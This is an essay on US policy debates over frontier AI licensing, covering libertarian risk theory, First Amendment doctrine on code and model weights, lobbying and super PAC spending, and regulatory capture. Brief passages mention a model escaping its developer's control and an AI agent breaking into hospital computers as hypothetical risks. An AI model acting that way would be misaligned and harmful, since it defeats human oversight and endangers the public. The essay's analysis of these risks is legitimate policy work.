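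Frazier would have Congress charter several specialised private evaluators, each answering to an agency that already works in the field. One for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The evaluators could test and audit models, but an order to suspend a model would have to come from a federal agency or wait for a prompt independent review. Frazier, a Cato writer who takes the risk seriously, thus accepts a power to block models, with limits on who may use it and how. He still held to the presumption a month later, when he wrote in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* that new governance should deal with clear market failures, or with legal uncertainty that holds back development.

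Juan Londono, a policy analyst at Cato, argued in the Washington Examiner that an administration that answers every AI advance with "panic and heavier regulation" does not have much of a policy. In October 2026, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he called a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step". A week later, in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, he warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. His November article, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, recommended light-touch legislation that addresses "core concerns".

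Londono is right that an advance in capability is not by itself a reason for a new law. But his argument is strongest against rules that officials improvise, and much weaker against a law that states in advance which dangerous abilities trigger which duties.

Bans draw the sharpest libertarian criticism. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman of the free-market R Street Institute said the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and "advanced computation".

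Del Schlangen examined the bill's wording in the libertarian magazine Reason in November. The bill would outlaw any system with even one "precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One such trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had already said that today's models can automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw products that people now use. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

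Schlangen's broader complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Many ordinary laws also punish risky conduct before it causes harm. Police arrest drunk drivers who have not hit anyone, and few libertarians think they should wait until someone is hit. The complaint about vague wording would still apply however much risk estimates rose, but Congress could address it with better drafting. People who object to punishment before any harm occurs need a theory of when a risk is serious enough to justify force.

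### Imposing a risk on other people

Nozick looked for such a theory in the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk". He started with harms that are certain and asked why people shouldn't be allowed to break each other's arms as long as they pay compensation afterwards. He answered that everyone would live in fear, including people whose arms are never broken, and that compensating the victims would not make up for this fear. He concluded that the state may forbid such acts outright.

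Risks are harder, because almost everything we do puts others in some danger. Forbidding every act that might harm someone would outlaw driving, but allowing every act that will probably do no harm would permit playing Russian roulette on a stranger, who has a five in six chance of surviving. The natural solution is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid acts above some limit, but Nozick saw that the natural-rights tradition could not accept this, because it holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a harm that is sure to happen violates rights however small it is, it is hard to see why a risk of harm should have to exceed some limit. Nozick found no principled line between the risks to allow and those to forbid.

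He did propose that when the state forbids someone to do an ordinary and important thing because it is unusually dangerous in that person's case, the people who become safer should compensate that person for the disadvantage. His example is a person with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive. He did not intend compensation for people whom the state stops from playing Russian roulette on others.

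An AI developer could claim to be in the position of Nozick's epileptic, since writing software is an ordinary activity and a licensing rule singles out a few companies. But the more likely it is that training a model will cause mass death, the more the developer resembles the man with the revolver. Under Nozick's theory, a higher risk estimate can therefore remove the objection to coercion by changing the view of what the developer is doing, without anyone weighing liberty against safety.

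Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In an argument for what he calls "apocalypse insurance", he starts from libertarian premises and concludes that AI developers must stop.

Soares begins with the saying that your right to swing your fist ends where my nose begins, so a libertarian can object to being punched without breaking his principles. He then imagines a neighbour whose factory spreads lead dust that threatens your child. A common libertarian answer is to charge the owner for the damage, which gives the owner a reason to find a safer metal. That fails if the damage exceeds the owner's wealth, because the victims then bear the rest. Insurance solves this problem for ordinary disasters. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing ten times more damage than they can pay for, each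 can contribute to a common fund.

People who take large risks without insurance keep the gains if things go well and leave others with the losses if they don't. Soares calls this "just theft with extra steps". Ordinary insurance doesn't solve the problem for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim and an insurer could sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares concludes that the developer must pay everyone whose life is at risk, in advance, enough for each of them to accept the danger. In Soares's view, developers who can't afford this are taking something that isn't theirs and should stop.

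In this argument from liberty, a higher risk estimate strengthens the demand for restriction. As a rough calculation, suppose each of eight billion people would accept a small risk of death at a rate of $1 million per life. If the chance of extinction is 1%, each person is owed $10,000, for a total of $80 trillion, well over half of what the world produces in a year. If the chance is one in ten thousand, each person is owed $100, for a total of $800 billion. If it is one in a million, the total is $8 billion, which a large AI company could pay.

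Libertarians can object that people disagree about the danger. Someone who shares LeCun's view would sell their consent for a dollar, while someone who shares Soares's might refuse any price, and a single refusal would block the project if everyone had to consent. Nobody lives by that standard, since aeroplanes fly over people who never agreed to it. Soares says that the exact calculation would be subtle and that he isn't offering a complete scheme. The objection weakens the case for his price more than for his principle, because a libertarian who rejects the price still has to say what a company owes to people whose lives it puts at risk.

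His argument directly supports a duty to pay, and the nearest ordinary policy to that would be compulsory insurance, not a licensing office. Soares nevertheless favours a worldwide shutdown enforced by states as a last resort, because he does not think the world can organise the non-coercive system he would prefer. Someone can accept that developers are wronging the public and still doubt that governments would stop them competently.

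### Dean Ball's four reasons

Dean Ball reaches a milder conclusion from similar premises. He is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group, and worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2026, he describes himself as a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy and says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". That includes laws on algorithmic discrimination, misinformation and AI's effect on jobs, as well as pauses and bans. He is sceptical of existential risk, but he supports rules on catastrophic risks, by which he means extreme damage from people misusing AI, and gives four reasons.

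Ball's simplest reason for government action is that catastrophes are very bad. He also thinks that defending the country is a central reason for having a state at all, so even a minimal state has a duty to guard against them. His economic reason is that an AI company would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, which makes the damage partly an externality. If criminals used an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion in damage, the company, which he valued at $800 billion, could not pay for it. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, the threat of a lawsuit adds little, so liability alone gives the company too little reason to spend money on preventing the worst cases.

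Ball's last reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the state will step in anyway. National security officials will not ignore a technology that works as a weapon, and he fears that they will try to keep it for themselves. This would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deny everyone else the benefits. He therefore wants libertarians to help define the state's role while they still can. He also wants private institutions to stand between the government and the companies, and borrows the economist Tyler Cowen's call for "sustainable methods of perpetual interference".

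The other reasons all grow stronger as catastrophe becomes more likely. The fourth depends instead on what officials believe about the danger, and would apply even if they were wrong. In terms of the formula, Ball argues that doing nothing risks an equally bad outcome, a state monopoly on advanced AI, and that a modest rule now reduces that risk. A libertarian who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept this argument.

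The government's June order blocking foreigners' access to two Anthropic models was an example of what Ball feared. According to the legal research group LawAI, the company in practice had to withdraw one of them, Fable 5, from everyone. LawAI describes the order as a "de facto licensing regime" and calls for a federal law to replace such improvisation. The order supports Ball's forecast that officials will act once they are alarmed, although it doesn't show that a milder law would have satisfied them.

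Kristian Stout, an economic-policy lawyer, replied to Ball in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026). Private verifiers would need licences, access to companies' systems, and power to demand information and suspend certificates. Stout thinks this would reorganise state oversight around new intermediaries, not replace it. He prefers clear rules against particular kinds of misuse, and perhaps bank-style identity checks for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. He also wants defensive AI to spread widely. These measures address misuse by customers and would become more attractive if misuse became more likely. They would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control before it has any customers.

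### Code, weights and output as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Opponents who rely on it argue that a model is made of code and data and that both are speech, so requiring permission to release a model is like requiring permission to publish a book. American law treats such a requirement for books as a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it is published, and courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

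Their favourite precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export any version of it. Later rules treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export. A federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein, two to one.

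The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can operate a machine. The judges replied that a little direct functionality does not remove the protection expression otherwise has, since computers would soon respond to spoken commands too. The ruling covered only source code and did not decide whether object code, the version a machine runs, is also protected.

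The decision is a much weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. Four months later, a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, according to the order in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government then relaxed its export rules, and the full court never ruled. Other appeal courts have since agreed that source code can be expression, but they have often upheld restrictions on what it does. In 2001, for example, one allowed a ban on distributing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs.

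AI developers write source code, but a licensing rule would mainly concern weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write and discuss them, but that weights are not, because they instruct a machine and no person can read them. Both work for AI safety organisations and support licensing. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) takes a similar view of what models produce. He argues that people cannot specify a model's outputs in advance, because the model learns its code and the code is too complex for anyone to interpret.

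The lawyer Michel Paradis nearly reverses this ranking in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that algorithms are mostly instructions, which courts protect less, while a language model's weights represent a body of human speech that the model's makers chose. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so the choice of training data expresses a point of view. People can't read the weights directly, but they can't read the pits on a CD either, and the recording is still protected.

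Paradis's argument is good when applied to the choice of training data, but it proves less than he needs. A licensing office that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not judge the viewpoint of the model's training data. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers is also hard to describe as speaking. The speech argument is stronger when the danger comes from information that a person reads, such as instructions for a weapon.

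Free-speech groups have concentrated on rules about what chatbots may say. In March 2026 TechFreedom, a technology policy group in Washington, published *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (TechFreedom, 2026), a paper by its lawyer Corbin Barthold, who summed it up by saying "Attacks on AI-generated speech are attacks on you". His argument depends on the rights of listeners and doesn't require a chatbot to have any. The Supreme Court has often held that Americans have a right to receive information and judge it for themselves. Barthold points out that the Court has protected flag burning and lies about military honours, and he warns against bending the rule because a case is tragic. He added in *AI and the First Amendment* that the alternative is a government that decides which answers AI may give.

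Cato's David Inserra has also described AI regulation as a threat to free expression, and in *Cato Expert* he condemned Colorado's AI law as government control over speech. That law mainly addressed discrimination in automated decisions, so his criticism doesn't apply directly to frontier rules. At a September 2026 panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said that some of what developers do is expressive, and that both "everything is speech" and "nothing is speech" are wrong (transcript in NetCaucus, 2026).

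Courts have given opponents little to rely on so far. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue over her son's suicide, which followed long conversations with a chatbot. The judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University now also argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

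A federal court in San Jose ruled in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects platforms' decisions to block speech but not their decisions to recommend it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) describes the ruling as very bad. The case concerned large technology platforms, not chatbots, but the distinction between blocking and recommending speech could matter to AI companies later.

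### What courts would ask of a licensing law

Even if courts decide that models are speech, the government may still regulate them, but its laws must pass a test that is stricter for some kinds of law than for others.

| Test | Kind of law | Government's interest | Fit between the law and the interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Restricts speech without regard to its message, such as limits on loudspeakers | Important | Must not burden much more speech than necessary |
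| Strict scrutiny | Restricts speech because of its content | Compelling | Narrowly tailored, with no less restrictive way to do the job |
| Classic prior restraint | Forbids a particular publication in advance | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | The ban must prevent that damage |

Licensing schemes must also meet the conditions set in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The licensing office must decide quickly, the applicant must have prompt access to a court, and the government must carry the burden of proof. The rules in *Bernstein* fell far short of these conditions. Agencies had 90 days to decide on an application, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred it to the President, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. Officials judged each case by whether it was consistent with national security and foreign policy, which left them free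 to decide almost anything.

A higher risk estimate makes the government's interest easier to prove. Preventing mass death is plainly a compelling interest, and courts don't always require proof that the danger is imminent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent would cover a model that helps people make biological weapons, but that judges may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

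A probability from a survey would not be enough, however. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state had not proved that the games caused harm. The Court said that the state bears the risk of uncertainty, which is the reverse of Bengio's position. A judge could therefore believe there was a 10% chance of disaster and still rule against the law for lack of evidence.

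A higher estimate of the risk does not make a badly targeted law more precise. Suppose that 200 models exceed the usual computing threshold and that five of them could help someone create a pandemic. A law that holds back all 200 until an office approves them would delay 195 that could not, whether the chance of a pandemic is 1% or 20%. It also would not cover a model below the threshold with the same ability. If the government could test for that ability first and restrict only the models that have it, the broader law would probably fail strict scrutiny.

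Evidence about the alternatives could change the result. If no test can reliably pick out the dangerous models, or if narrower laws have already failed, the broad rule may be the least restrictive one that works. A higher risk estimate alone doesn't show whether narrower measures work.

Opponents of licensing can also point to the one case in which a court stopped a publication because of the danger of nuclear weapons. In 1979 a federal judge barred The Progressive, a small magazine, from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The judge reasoned that the danger of a weapon that could end all speech could justify limiting some speech. While the case was on appeal, another newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case. The judge's reasoning supports the view that enough danger overrides the First Amendment, but the outcome suggests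 a problem with restricting openly published models, since restraining one publisher does nothing once another has released the same thing.

So even if opponents estimated the risk as higher, the legal objection would still apply, but as a set of demands about how to write the law. The clearest demands are narrow criteria, a deadline for decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. The damage threshold in Anthropic's draft bill answers the complaint about unlimited discretion better than the rules in *Bernstein* did, though it may have other faults. Rules about a company's internal use of a model are also easier to defend, because they don't cut off public access to speech that anyone had offered.

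Transparency rules also raise a free-speech problem because they compel companies to speak. Courts usually let the government require plain factual statements about a product, such as warnings. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to give opinions on controversial subjects. Under this approach, a rule requiring AI companies to report accidents would probably survive a legal challenge, but one requiring them to publish their opinion of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe would be more vulnerable.

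Some people who cite the First Amendment are predicting how judges will rule, so they should accept a law that judges uphold. Others think the government should never control access to knowledge, whatever the courts decide. LeCun's comparison with the printing press seems to reflect this belief. A court ruling would not settle the question for this second group, and a higher risk estimate would matter to them only if they think the principle has a limit.

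### Right-to-compute laws

Montana has written a similar test into a statute that applies whether or not software is speech. Its Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes and connects this right to property and free expression. The state may restrict such ownership or use only in ways that are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted its own version, and lawmakers in states such as Ohio have introduced similar bills.

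Under such a law, a state that wanted to limit training runs above 10^26 operations would have to show that no milder measure would work. This test is close to strict scrutiny, applied to the computers themselves. Someone who thinks that model weights are only numbers, and so not speech protected by the First Amendment, could still rely on such a law to oppose the limit.

Montana's act allows the state to restrict the right when it has a compelling interest, defined as one "of the highest order in protecting the public". Its examples include having a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls. Preventing a catastrophe would surely qualify, so legislators who feared one could act under the statute if they had evidence that their rule was necessary. They could also amend or repeal the statute by an ordinary vote, and it cannot stop Congress from passing a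 federal licensing law. In practice, the act makes state officials prove that a restriction is justified before they impose it, which Narayanan and Kapoor also ask of them.

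## Opposition based on commercial interest

A rule that costs a company money gives its leaders a reason to oppose it, even if they agree that the danger is real. This reason is unusually strong in AI because most of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who own no part of the company.

### What a company can lose

In Dean Ball's example from Hyperdimensional, a cyberattack does $5 trillion in damage and the company behind the model is worth $800 billion. Shareholders have limited liability, so courts can't take their houses or savings to pay the company's debts. They can lose at most $800 billion however large the damage is, so the victims would bear the other $4.2 trillion.

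Now suppose that a rule would halve the risk of that disaster, cost the company $10 billion and cost nobody else anything. (Apart from Ball's two figures, these numbers are invented.) The break-even estimate is $10 billion ÷ (0.5 × $5 trillion), or 0.4%, for society and $10 billion ÷ (0.5 × $800 billion), or 2.5%, for the company's owners. The table shows what the rule would save each of them, for comparison with its $10 billion cost.

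| Risk estimate | Expected loss prevented for society | Expected loss prevented for the owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | $5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 0.4% | $10 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 1% | $25 billion | $4 billion |
| 2.5% | $62.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 5% | $125 billion | $20 billion |

If the risk is between 0.4% and 2.5%, the rule benefits the public but costs the owners money. Executives who put the risk at 2% could agree with everything in a safety researcher's report and still save their shareholders money by lobbying against the rule.

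A bigger disaster widens the gap. If it caused $50 trillion in damage, society's break-even estimate would fall to 0.04%, but the owners' would stay at 2.5% because they would lose everything in the smaller disaster too. Small companies have even less reason to support the rule. A start-up worth $1 billion that would have to spend $100 million on compliance has a break-even estimate of 20%. If compliance cost more than $500 million, its owners would lose from the rule even if disaster were certain. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in many start-ups, are in a similar position because they can lose no more than they invested.

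Part of the cost depends on what competitors do. Suppose $6 billion of the $10 billion is business the company would lose to rivals while it finished its tests. If the law makes the rivals test too, the cost drops to $4 billion and the owners' break-even estimate drops to 1%. So executives can sensibly refuse to slow down alone while asking for a law that slows everyone. Amodei argues in his November essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

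A commenter on Ball's essay thought the market already rewards caution, because companies with a reputation for safety should pay less for capital and insurance. That is plausible for ordinary accidents. But investors worry about losing their investment, and insurers about paying out up to the policy limit, so neither would charge the company for the $4.2 trillion in losses that strangers would bear.

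The calculation also leaves out executives' personal motives. They and their families would have to live through a pandemic like everyone else, and some went into AI because they feared the technology. They may want the rule well before it benefits shareholders financially.

Commercial interest delays a change of mind but doesn't rule it out. If the risk doubled every year, the owners would reach their break-even estimate a little over two and a half years after society reached its own. Executives can also become less supportive of rules, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did between his Senate testimony in 2023 and in 2025.

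### What each side has spent

The largest campaign against strict AI rules is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would back friendly politicians in both parties. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's finances, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million.

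Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network had announced more than $140 million by April 2026. Citation Needed counts only $80.8 million in the super PACs' disclosures. The gap may partly reflect an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. The super PACs spent $37.6 million on 50 races. They spent the most, $8.2 million, opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

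The network wants one federal framework instead of many state laws. This has some merit, since fifty sets of paperwork raise compliance costs without making anyone much safer. But Citation Needed describes the aim as overriding stronger state rules, and a weaker federal law would reduce the risk less.

Meta has separately put $65 million into super PACs to help elect state candidates friendly to the industry, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). It presented the spending as a response to burdensome state AI bills. Not all of the spending concerns frontier AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that a Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where the company owns data centres and officials are debating whether to regulate them.

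Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to lawmakers between elections. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, as Bloomberg Government calculated. The consumer group Public Citizen, in Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, over a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The biggest spenders were older technology companies:

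| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Federal lobbying in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million in January–March, $5.9 million in July–September |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million in January–June |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $5 million in January–June |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million in January–June |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $2.2 million in January–June |

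Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which also gives figures for Alphabet and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) and Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported Meta's spending for two quarters of 2026. The 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The half-year figures come from the Financial Times, as reported by the Norwegian news site digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic, which supports stricter rules, spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, and more than OpenAI did in the same period.

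These totals are a poor measure of opposition to frontier AI rules because the companies also lobby on other issues. Meta lobbies about social media, and Nvidia, whose lobbying budget grew sevenfold in 2025, has a large stake in whether it may sell advanced chips to China. Lobbying spending is clearly rising, but its purpose is less clear. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier.

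Supporters of AI regulation also have large donors. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI rules, and in July Anthropic gave another $20 million. The company says neither gift can go towards electing candidates. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million from all its donors, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

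Affiliated super PACs do spend on elections. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.15 million in personal gifts from Amodei and five Anthropic employees, $1 million of it from Amodei. It also records $23.3 million in spending, of which $13.2 million supported Bores. In his race, the one most directly about frontier AI rules, the supporters' network spent more than Leading the Future did. Nationally, the opponents had more money. Leading the Future and Meta had together announced about $205 million by April, roughly two and a half times what Public First Action had raised by June.

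Even the opponents' sums are small compared with what the companies have at stake. In the invented example the rule costs $10 billion, so $80 million spent against it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the rule passing by 0.8 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI is safe and someone who puts the risk at 2% could both find that a good investment, so the donations are very weak evidence of the donors' risk estimates. Brockman had given his money to Leading the Future by September 2025, yet on 30 November 2026 he and Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become. The two positions are consistent if he objected mainly to state laws, but nobody could have predicted the memo from the donation.

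### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also accuse companies that ask for regulation of acting out of self-interest. In June, Nick Gillespie, an editor at Reason, recalled Mark Zuckerberg telling Congress in 2018 that complying with more rules is something "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources to go do", and that a new competitor might find it harder.

He was describing fixed costs, which don't grow with the size of the business. A yearly audit costing $20 million would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with $100 billion in revenue, and 20% at one with $100 million. If a rule costs a large developer $4 billion but drives away competitors whose customers are worth $6 billion to it, the developer makes a net gain of $2 billion. Its owners would then want the rule even if the risk were zero, and its customers would pay through higher prices.

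David Sacks has pressed this charge hardest. He is an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now helps lead the president's council of science advisers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to Amodei's first essay on slowing down, which came out in September. Sacks said the companies were free to slow down without asking for anything in return. He told them to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, "so you can form a cartel", and to stop seeking an approval process that would displace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm caused by their defective products.

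The worry about liability is reasonable, because a company could cite official approval in court as proof that it had been careful. Congress could prevent this by stating that approval is no defence, and Amodei already says he wants to keep tort law in place. But Sacks's proposal to let liability and market pressure discipline the companies has the weakness that Ball identified, since the company in Ball's example could pay for only 16% of the damage. From 9 December, Europe will extend strict liability, under which victims needn't prove carelessness, to stand-alone software. That will make cases easier to win, but it won't help victims collect damages that a bankrupt company can't pay.

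The dispute over antitrust is harder to settle. Companies that agreed to slow down would restrict supply, as a cartel does, and from outside it can be hard to tell whether the aim is to reduce danger or raise prices. Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it, but antitrust law makes such an agreement among competitors risky. He could reply that each company can stop by itself, but a company that did so would lose customers to the others, which is why they want to act together.

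Few people outside the AI companies trust them with a broad exemption. The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Critics of monopoly on the left agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides real leadership.

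In November, after Amodei's second essay, Sacks called the whole plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that big labs can absorb the plan's fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that it wouldn't work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

Anthropic had already answered this charge in February. It argued that good rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. The state laws it supported fit that description fairly well. For example, the annual audits in Illinois apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

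Sacks has a better case against the bill that Anthropic drafted. In October he objected that it would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller companies every year, and Sacks expected this one to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. He said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A threshold that rises over time or a revenue test would meet most of this objection to the bill's scope.

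A higher threshold that exempts small developers protects competition, but it does not address the risk from smaller models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

Some critics of Anthropic want more regulation than it does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf also observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively. He also doubts that evaluators who work inside a company can stay independent when they could apply for a much better-paid job there.

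In September, when Amodei's scheme for evaluators was voluntary, Karpf argued that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them. In November, Amodei asked Congress to require evaluators by law. That answers part of Karpf's criticism, but someone still has to decide who pays the evaluators.

Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In November he confirmed that it had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. This is some evidence against the charge, because a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have little reason to do it. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how much revenue or lead Anthropic lost through the delay.

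Amodei has proposed waiting before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait could help or hurt Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning the race. Anthropic would lose ground if competitors could keep working with older models during the wait, but it would keep its lead if everyone had to stop for the same period.

The fixed-cost theory also does not easily explain why Meta is paying to elect state politicians who will write fewer rules. If rules reliably protected large companies, Meta should welcome them, and Zuckerberg's remark suggests that he understood this advantage.

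### What a motive shows

A motive matters most when we have to take someone's word for something. A company that would lose money from a rule might, for example, call such rules useless 90% of the time when they are useless and 80% of the time when they work. The company could be right that a rule is useless, but its verdict should raise an undecided listener's confidence in that claim only from 50% to about 53%, because it would probably have said the same thing if the rule worked. If an independent expert calls useless rules useless 80% of the time and working rules useless only 20% of the time, the same verdict from the expert should raise the listener's confidence from 50% to 80%.

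A speaker's commercial interest matters much less when we can check the argument ourselves. Anyone can see that a $20 million audit is a bigger burden for a small company than for a large one, whether David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg or a professor points it out. Companies also know things that officials don't, such as how long a test takes and which customers would leave during it. They have reason to exaggerate, so a legislator should ask for the figures and compare them with what competitors report.

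Testimony against a speaker's own interest deserves more weight than usual. Amodei appears to give such testimony when he says that models like Anthropic's could cause a catastrophe and that the government should be able to block them. His warning counts for a lot if the rules would cost Anthropic more than they cost its competitors, but for rather little if Sacks is right that competitors would pay more. The argument about fixed costs therefore affects how far to trust the warning, but it can't show that the warning is false, because a technology can be dangerous even if a company profits from rules about it.

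The same goes for people with no company to protect. Ball complains that critics explain his support for rules on catastrophic risk by theorizing that he is "secretly pursuing 'regulatory capture'". His case rests on claims that readers can examine, such as that a single cyberattack could do more damage than an AI company is worth, and a hidden motive would not make that claim any more or less true.

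## Opposition based on doubts about regulators

People with no money at stake and no objection in principle may still oppose frontier AI rules because they expect officials to administer them badly. Officials may know too little to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Or they may know enough but be swayed by other concerns, such as the next election or a quarrel with a company. A good rule can also get worse over time, as lobbyists win exemptions and later officials use it for other purposes.

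Each of these problems has its own remedy. Money and expert staff can fix ignorance, but they don't change incentives, because an official who wants to please a president will use better information to do that. The usual protections against decay are expiry dates, published criteria and courts that can overturn decisions. So we can learn which problem worries an opponent by asking whether they would give the government's AI testers ten times as much money, since someone who worries only about ignorance should say yes.

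### Tabarrok's argument

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok wrote that worry about AI safety and support for government control are "highly correlated but they should not be". He accepts that AI companies impose risks on other people and that competition may push them to move too fast. But he argues that these flawed incentives justify government control only if governments can be relied on to improve them, and he thinks governments' own incentives are worse.

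Tabarrok expects politicians to neglect the harm from an existential catastrophe because most of it would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. He points out that governments load debt onto future generations and subsidise fossil fuels while ignoring a carbon tax. Governments do have strong reasons to want AI for war, policing and propaganda, and to protect well-organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions.

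Tabarrok's first historical case is nuclear technology. Governments strictly restricted civilian use while racing each other to build weapons. He expects the same with AI. Regulation may slow the technology overall, but he thinks it would speed up the most dangerous uses relative to the rest, because militaries would keep developing AI while everyone else waited.
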